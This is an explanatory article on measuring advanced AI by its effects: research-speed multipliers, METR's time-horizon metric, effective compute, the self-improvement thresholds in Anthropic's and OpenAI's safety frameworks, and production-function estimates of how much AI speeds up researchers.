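# Measuring advanced AI by research speed, discovery rates and economic growth

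## Why advanced AI is measured by its effects

Outcome measures track the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on the speed of research, the number of discoveries made each year and the rate of economic growth. The older practice is to test whether a machine can do what a person does. As AI systems came to match skilled people at more and more tasks, that comparison became less useful, and some researchers, forecasters and AI companies began to measure effects instead.

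### The ceiling of human-level milestones

"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" usually refer to a system that can do whatever mental work a person can do. This milestone does not measure how far a system exceeds human ability. A system that does every job about as well as a competent professional would meet it, and so would one that does every job better than the best specialist alive, in a hundredth of the time.

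Ordinary tests have the same defect in a milder form. When people write the questions and mark the answers, a perfect score doesn't show whether a system barely reached the top of the scale or could have answered much harder questions.

One solution is to extend the human scale beyond the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. Their next milestone requires more skill than any human has, so they define it using the gap between the median and top researchers at an AI company. The new system must be above the top researcher by twice that gap. This is ingenious, but nobody has met such a researcher, and it is hard to say how anyone would recognise one.

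For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate how many times faster AI software would improve with such a system in use than with no AI help at all. They put it at 5 for a system that can replace the best programmers, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the next milestone, and 2,000 for a system that far outdoes the best human at every mental task. They admit that these forecasts rest largely on intuition. Still, the multiplier is an attractive measure because it could keep rising past 2,000, where the list ends for lack of further milestones to name.

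Comparing AI with people is still useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees. Comparison with people can therefore still measure improvement on work like this. Human performance is now too low a standard mainly where computers can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. In other areas, people expect it to become too low in the future.

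*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a separate objection, which applies even to scores well below the maximum. It argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. If a model goes from 40 to 60 on one test and from 80 to 85 on another, it has improved, but we can't tell from the scores by how much or which gain was larger. On Lewis's view, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require such a scale, which nobody has.

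### Research speed, discoveries and growth

Outcome measures take their units from outside AI: weeks of research, solved problems, percentages of growth. They fall into three families.

A research multiplier compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it, or to the pace at some earlier time. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times that pace. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that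 METR had found most informative.

A discovery rate is the number of results produced in a given period. The simplest version would use a fixed list of, say, a hundred unsolved problems in mathematics and record how many are solved each year.

Growth measures track the whole economy or something that moves with it, such as energy consumption. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters how likely the world's energy consumption was to double or halve within a single year. Neither has ever happened, and METR chose the doubling as a broad sign of extremely rapid growth that would be hard to mistake for anything else.

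Measuring advanced AI by its effects is appealing for three reasons. The measures have no built-in top score, since research that can go twice as fast could conceivably go twenty or two thousand times as fast. People can use them without first agreeing on what intelligence is, a dispute that shows no sign of ending. They also track outcomes people care about, and a government wondering whether ten years of progress might arrive in one has little reason to be concerned with whether the system responsible counts as "general".

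The drawback of measuring AI by its effects is that other things can cause the same effects. Research at a company may speed up because its AI improved, because it bought more chips, or because it hired well. Distinguishing these causes requires a few terms.

### Compute, algorithms and baselines

"Compute" is the computation that chips perform. Training compute is what a company uses to train a model. Experiment compute is what it uses to test research ideas, not counting final training runs or serving customers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at a leading company, one big training run takes most of the compute, and research teams share the rest. Each team debugs its ideas in tiny runs and tests the better ones in a small run every week or so. Ideas that do well move to larger trials, and a few enter the big run.

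Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given ability with less training compute. A company can therefore get a better model by spending more computation or by spending it better, and effective compute puts both into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has gone up fourfold. In its survey, METR defined the rise more exactly as the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the methods available when developers built the earlier one. The team would have about three months to adapt those methods to a larger scale.

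This definition of effective compute is hard to apply because it depends on deciding when two models "match". Few tests give informative scores for both models when they are far apart in ability. Earlier work compared models by how well they predict text, but that misses much of what developers now add after the main training run, such as training in step-by-step reasoning. METR instead used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the two models' relative economic value. Effective compute therefore includes a judgment about usefulness, even though it looks like a physical quantity.

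Effective compute at a given date is a level, how fast it grows is a rate, and a multiplier is the ratio of two rates. People often confuse these. If a research multiplier stays at 2 for three years, AI is improving at twice the baseline speed during that time, rather than standing still.

Levels in AI tend to grow by multiplication, so tripling the speed of progress cubes the yearly growth factor. METR's forecasters had to judge whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress three times as fast. If, for illustration, effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew by a factor of a million in total. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. The eight AI forecasting experts in the survey gave a threefold speedup a median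 chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. With so few participants, neither figure deserves much weight.

A ratio of two rates is meaningless without a stated baseline, the rate in the denominator. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 (8 / 4.4) over the Opus 4.6 baseline.

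The 1.8 and METR's estimate of 2 for Anthropic are close in value but measure different things. The 1.8 compares one AI model with another on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people with no AI. The 2 compares a whole company's progress with its progress in an earlier period, when its staff already had some help from AI, and it includes the effect of any change in compute between the two periods. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers use a third baseline, an imaginary project that may not use AI for its research at all and whose compute hardly grows. Because the baselines differ, putting all three on one chart would be misleading.

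### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure in the field, falls between comparisons with humans and pure measures of outcomes. It uses human working time as its unit but has no upper limit.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the length of task, in human time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has the AI model try every task six times and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write such a curve is

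p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, which AI models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success varies among these tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from its difficulty, so METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

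What the measure does well is to put very different models on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, places GPT-2, a model from 2019, at about two seconds and GPT-5 at about three hours. No ordinary test could have given both a sensible mark. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 2026. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (Press accounts are looser: Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a figure of about a work week.)

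Estimates of the doubling time are much more reliable than estimates of the time horizons themselves. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, though the model had not changed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times, as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth rate from one model to the next is unaffected. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more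 skilled people, which might still bias the doubling time.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans does not provide the equal steps that Lewis asks for, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain.

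Even a measure with no upper limit needs tasks hard enough to test the best models, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model failed so few of the tasks. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November report extends the range with longer tasks, but METR had to estimate the human time for most of them because timing experts on week-long jobs is slow and expensive.

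The tasks also have clearer instructions than most work, and answers that a program can check. METR's November report therefore added some that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps count against forecasters who read the chart as a measure of all research work more than against METR, which has long warned that horizons on different kinds of work could differ by several orders of magnitude.

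If such a carefully defined number can shift this much with the choice of tasks, measures that cover a whole company or economy need at least as much scrutiny. Do they track intelligence, or would more chips, experiments and staff raise them just as well? Are they really unbounded, or does something in the world, such as the time an experiment takes to run, stop them from rising long before they reach the end of the scale?

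## What a research-speed multiplier is

The best-known research multiplier comes from *Takeoff Forecast*. To define it, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine two versions of the leading AI company. In one, the staff use AI as they please to improve their methods. In the other, they may not use any AI from after 2024 for this purpose. Neither version may add much compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI needs to make as much algorithmic progress as the company with AI makes in one:

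multiplier = weeks needed without AI / weeks needed with AI

At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI is worth five weeks without it.

### The AI 2027 table

Kokotajlo and Lifland use these multipliers to forecast how quickly AI would pass from one milestone to the next. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take without help from AI if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. They ran a simulation that shortened this time by the multiplier, which rose from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. The table gives their median estimates, which assume no increase in training compute.

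| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
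| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

Dividing the human-only time by the time with AI gives the average multiplier over a step. For the step from coder to researcher, 4 / 0.3 is about 13, which lies between 5 and 25 as it should. The averages for the later steps are about 63 and 590. These are only rough checks, because they divide one median by another and because the four years exclude a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. The medians are also very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

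The multipliers are just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 by listing the ways very fast coding would help a company, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, guessing the gain from each and multiplying the guesses. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. They accept that the first method's failure for the superhuman researcher is a reason to suspect that the 5 is also too high.

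The milestones all compare an AI system with people. The multiplier is a ratio of two speeds, but it still involves people because its denominator is the speed of a company run by human researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also had to extrapolate from differences between human researchers to estimate every multiplier above 25 in the table. They asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, with a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments alone. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so they squared 3.25 to get roughly 10, then multiplied 25 by that to reach 250.

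### The revised model of December 2025

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released a new model of the same process. The group renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and stopped assigning a guessed value to each milestone. Uplift now depends on how much coding AI has automated and on its research taste, meaning its skill in choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Experiment compute is also an explicit input now, so faster coding helps less when compute is scarce.

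The milestones changed too:

- An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. Working without human coders, and on 5% of the company's compute, it gets as much done as the human coders would with no AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher has research taste equal to the top human researcher's and can automate all of AI research.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher keeps its old definition, based on the gap between the median and top researchers.
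- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An Artificial Superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Automated Coder is a more modest milestone than the old superhuman coder, which had to work 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. All five milestones still depend on comparison with people.

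The revision also corrected a mistake in the group's earlier model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In that model, an AI that doubled the speed of software research also doubled the growth rate of software efficiency indefinitely. In practice, researchers use up the easy ideas first, and each further gain takes more work. The new model includes this effect, uses smaller speed-ups for early systems and counts experiment compute. With these and other changes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved about three to five years later. The group attributed more of its change of mind to better modelling than to new evidence about AI.

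### What "four times more productive" can mean

Companies rarely define the multipliers they publish this carefully. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from a model called Mythos Preview, but published almost no detail about the survey behind the figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes four things such a claim could mean.

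Serial labour acceleration, or researcher uplift, is how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is now with AI. The speed-up applies to everything they do, including meetings, reading and thinking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days while one day passes outside.

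Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company would have to be, with similar people and no AI, to get as much done as it does with AI. It is normally higher than the serial figure for the same benefit, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. Some work can't be split up, and the rest needs coordination.

Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It is the easiest of these measures to imagine, and many people probably have it in mind when they answer a survey.

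The share of work done by AI could be a share of lines of code, of tasks or of hours. OpenAI says that its AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*), which makes the agents' share 75%. This share implies that the researchers have become four times as productive only if an agent's day of work is worth as much as a researcher's and directing the agents takes none of the researchers' time.

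A survey that METR published in May 2026 drew a related distinction between speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer to build by hand. The gain in speed is large, but if the dashboard matters little to the project, the gain in value is small, and the researcher would probably never have built it without AI. METR therefore asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These questions correspond roughly to serial and parallel acceleration. The median answers to the value questions were between 1.4 and 2, while the median gain in speed was 3.

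An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. Ten researchers each work a 40-hour week, for a total of 400 hours. Without AI, they would complete ten experiments in that time. With AI, they complete 15 and also produce dashboards, polished charts and documentation that would have taken 1,000 hours by hand. Together, these extras are worth about as much to the project as one more experiment. The researchers spend 160 hours doing work themselves and 240 directing the AI and checking its output.

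Without AI, the 15 experiments would have taken 600 hours and the extras 1,000, so the team did 1,600 hours' worth of work in a 400-hour week. The week's work is as valuable as 16 experiments instead of ten. Suppose also that a team without AI would need 20 people to produce that much value, because larger teams lose time to coordination.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | 1,600 hours / 400 hours | 4 |
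| Parallel labour acceleration | 20 people / 10 people | 2 |
| Serial labour acceleration | 16 experiments / 10 experiments | 1.6 |
| Share of work done by AI | 1,440 hours / 1,600 hours | 90% |

The company could truthfully announce that AI had made its researchers four times as fast, or that AI did 90% of the work. Anyone who took the 90% to mean a tenfold gain would overstate the serial figure by a factor of about six.

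The difference is large enough to change forecasts. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that serial acceleration at Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55. If it had been 4, the essay's median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years.

### Baselines, dates and the thing being sped up

A well-defined kind of uplift still needs a baseline, and more than one is reasonable. Redwood's definition compares a present-day company with one that has no AI, or only AI from 2020. Kokotajlo and Lifland's baseline excludes AI from after 2024. A later cut-off gives a lower multiplier because the comparison company keeps more of its AI tools.

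It is also hard to say what "without AI" should exclude. Developers now use AI models to generate training data and to grade the answers of models in training. If the comparison company could not do this either, it might be unable to build a modern model, and the multiplier would be enormous even if AI had never helped researchers with their everyday work. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore allow AI a fixed role in generating data or as the subject of experiments, but not in improving the training process or in choosing, designing or carrying out experiments.

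The multiplier also depends on the size of the comparison company. Suppose a company lets go of researchers whose work AI has taken over. If the baseline were its remaining staff working without AI, the baseline would become slower and the multiplier would jump, even though the AI hadn't changed. To prevent this, Kokotajlo and Lifland base the comparison on a single imaginary company whose staff and chips grow according to earlier trends. This makes the multiplier more consistent, but it means comparing real companies with a hypothetical one.

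A multiplier can describe a moment or a period. If it rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a year, the speed at the end of the year is three times the baseline, but the average over the year is twice the baseline. Both figures are correct, and a company with a fast-improving model will get a much higher figure by reporting its latest month than the year's average.

The difference grows when ideas become harder to find. Redwood's calculations and the AI 2027 multiplier both leave this effect out, so they measure how much research gets done per week given the ideas still available. A company with AI reaches the difficult ideas sooner, so a constant multiplier of 2 on research effort will produce less than twice the progress over several years.

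A multiplier may apply to researchers' labour, to algorithmic progress or to AI progress as a whole. These multipliers differ because researchers also need compute for experiments to develop better methods, and companies also improve their models by training on more chips. Redwood estimates that a fourfold serial acceleration would speed up AI research by a factor of about 2.15 and overall AI progress by about 1.75. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much compute matters. The AI 2027 multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, so it is not comparable with a staff survey or a measure of how fast a company's models are improving.

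### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

These choices matter in practice because AI companies have written research multipliers into their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's models can cross either by being able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or through what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

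For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes in large part from automated research, rather than from more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

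Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, a company would make two years of such progress in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. If compute still tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, doubling AI progress through research alone requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress.

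Anthropic has repeatedly changed the wording of its AI research threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the higher of two such thresholds was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". An appendix defined this as fitting two years of growth in effective compute, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred more loosely to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which is a much lower bar.

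Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, specified that the threshold refers to progress in capabilities. It also dropped the comparison with 2018 to 2024 and compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, which nobody can observe. In July Anthropic added a comparison with the past rate of progress. Suppose that progress without AI would have fallen to half its former pace, and that AI has brought it back up to that pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, which is enough for the April comparison, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because whatever is slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has found this difficult to define.

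The July version is easier to check, because a company can look up how fast its models improved in the past. It is also harder to meet, because progress now has to be twice as fast on both comparisons. Deciding what caused the speed-up still requires a judgment about what would have happened without AI, but Anthropic only needs to find it plausible that AI was responsible. Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

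Crossing the threshold would make a model "highly capable" under the policy. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. This obligation would last only as long as Anthropic believed it had a significant lead.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

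OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

*Self-improvement* is one of the capabilities OpenAI's framework tracks, and a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways. The "leading indicator", meant as the earlier warning, is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is a fivefold acceleration in producing a new generation of models, sustained for several months. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses both a comparison with human researchers and a measure of speed.

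OpenAI's figure is far more permissive than Anthropic's, so a company could go well beyond dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's sense without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, double speed means 81-fold growth, while five times the speed means about 59,000-fold growth (9 to the fifth power).

The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that nobody could measure the threshold. OpenAI has not defined how much better a model must be to count as a new generation, how to compare one generation with another, or how long "several months" is. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators.

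The critique proposes that OpenAI should stop when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, and that an independent body should make the decision. Two months is at least a definite number, but METR already has to estimate the human time for most of its longest tasks, so this threshold might be nearly as open to dispute as a new generation of models. OpenAI may settle some of these questions itself, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

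## From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds by how fast models improve, but most of the figures that AI companies publish describe how much code their staff write or how productive they feel. Converting these figures into a rate of AI progress takes a formula for how coding, other research work and compute combine. The result depends heavily on which formula is used. Published estimates of how many times faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress range from about 5 to about 40.

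### Production functions and elasticity

A production function relates output to the amount of each input. For a bakery, it might give the number of loaves produced from a given amount of flour and hours of work. In AI research, the main inputs are researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Labour consists of coding and everything else researchers do, such as reading, planning experiments and interpreting results.

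How much adding one input helps depends on how well it can replace the others. Left and right shoes are complements, since more left shoes are no use without more right ones. Butter and margarine are substitutes, since a cook with plenty of one has little need for the other.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a given amount of code by 1% relative to other research work. A company that uses its time well will then raise the ratio of code to other work by σ per cent. If σ is 0, the ratio is fixed, as with left and right shoes. If σ is 1, the company spends the same share of its time on coding as before and gets more code. If σ is above 1, it moves time into coding, because code can replace some of the other work. If σ is below 1, it moves time from coding to the other work, which is now the bottleneck.

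The Cobb-Douglas function, the most common production function, assumes an elasticity of exactly 1:

Y = c^β × w^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, c is the quantity of code, w is the quantity of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Both c and w are relative to their levels before AI, so they start at 1. If β is one half, each doubling of the code multiplies output by the square root of 2, about 1.4.

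The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", allows any elasticity:

Y = [β × c^ρ + (1 − β) × w^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The other symbols mean the same as before, and ρ (rho) is the elasticity in the form the formula needs. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, more code can raise output only up to a limit if the amount of other work stays the same. With σ at 0.5 and β at one half, for example, even unlimited code would only double output.

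### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa, a METR researcher, used both functions to interpret a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors to the company's code merged 8 times as much of it per day, on average, as contributors had in 2021 to 2024. (To merge code is to add it to the shared codebase.) Kwa assumed that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that AI gives no help with anything except code. Other work then stays at 1, and the Cobb-Douglas function gives

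researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how well code substitutes for other research work, so an elasticity of 1 is a guess. Kwa found that the guess hardly matters. With the CES function, and researchers who divide their time as well as possible, two equations hold:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is researcher uplift, g is how many times more code a researcher writes in an hour of coding, and M is the rise in total code output. M differs from g because researchers change how many hours they spend coding. Anthropic reported M, so the equations give U and g for any elasticity.

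| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time spent coding, with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift is close to 3 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers largely stop coding and turn to the work that is holding them up, so they must code far faster to produce 8 times as much code in the little time they still spend on it. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so producing 8 times as much code takes only a modest speed-up per hour.

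This stability is a lucky accident of the number 8. For elasticities near 1, Kwa gives the change in the natural logarithm of uplift, compared with the Cobb-Douglas result, as approximately

β × (1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The terms in square brackets are two opposite effects of a higher elasticity. The negative term arises because researchers put more hours into coding, so speed accounts for less of the rise in code. The positive term arises because a given speed-up is worth more when code can replace other work. The two cancel when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and they still almost cancel at M = 8. If code output had risen 30-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5. This near-cancellation may not last, since a simple extrapolation puts Anthropic's code output at more than 10 times the old level by the end of June.

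The table also suggests a lower bound on the elasticity. Kwa thinks it reasonable that staff still spend more than 17% of their time coding and that they code less than 23 times faster, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. If the elasticity were 0, code output could not even have tripled, because researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. This reasoning depends on staff writing only as much code as is useful. Someone who is sure that code can't replace thinking could instead conclude that much of the new code is waste.

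The share of time spent coding matters far more than the elasticity. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. The 50% figure is roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable, which is weak evidence for the most important number in the calculation after the 8.

### Padding, dashboards and other discounts

The figure of 8 is also questionable, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which a mistake could ruin a large experiment. In a second model, Kwa splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work, treats the two as complements, and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the model implies that AI now speeds up low-stakes code about 23 times and high-stakes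 code about 2.8 times, for an uplift of 2.5. Other plausible divisions give an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to write more lines of code for the same result. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which cuts the rise in code from 8-fold to 4.4-fold and the uplift in the two-part model to between about 1.8 and 2.1.

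The timing of the increase suggests that verbosity does not explain most of it. Code per contributor rose to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise was all padding, contributors would still be producing 3.2 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of 1.8.

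Code that works but hardly matters is harder to allow for. METR staff now have AI build visualisers for the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. The formulas already discount such extras to some extent, because each additional line of code is worth less than the one before. There is also a lower limit on the extras' value. A researcher who willingly spends an hour getting code that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think it worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, which is a twenty-fifth of the value of 25 hours of ordinary coding. But people don't always spend their time so sensibly. Kwa concedes that coding with AI can be fun, and staff whose employer publishes its code counts have another reason to produce a lot of code.

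Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the analysis, gives these discounts more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to 1.6. Redwood Research had guessed almost exactly that for April without using code counts. Rush also questions whose code the figure covers, since Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If much of the increase came from people outside research, it would be weaker evidence of faster research.

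Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, and if it also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5. Anything from 1.5 to 4 seems defensible, because the result depends heavily on the share of time spent coding and the value of the extra code.

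### From uplift to AI progress

Researchers who work 2.5 times faster do not make AI improve 2.5 times faster, because they still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests this formula for algorithmic progress:

research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would have been without AI. Labour is the researcher uplift, and experiment compute is 1 if the company has no more of it than it would have had anyway. The exponents sum to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that if everyone worked ten times faster and had ten times the compute, research would go ten times faster. The formula is again a Cobb-Douglas function, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

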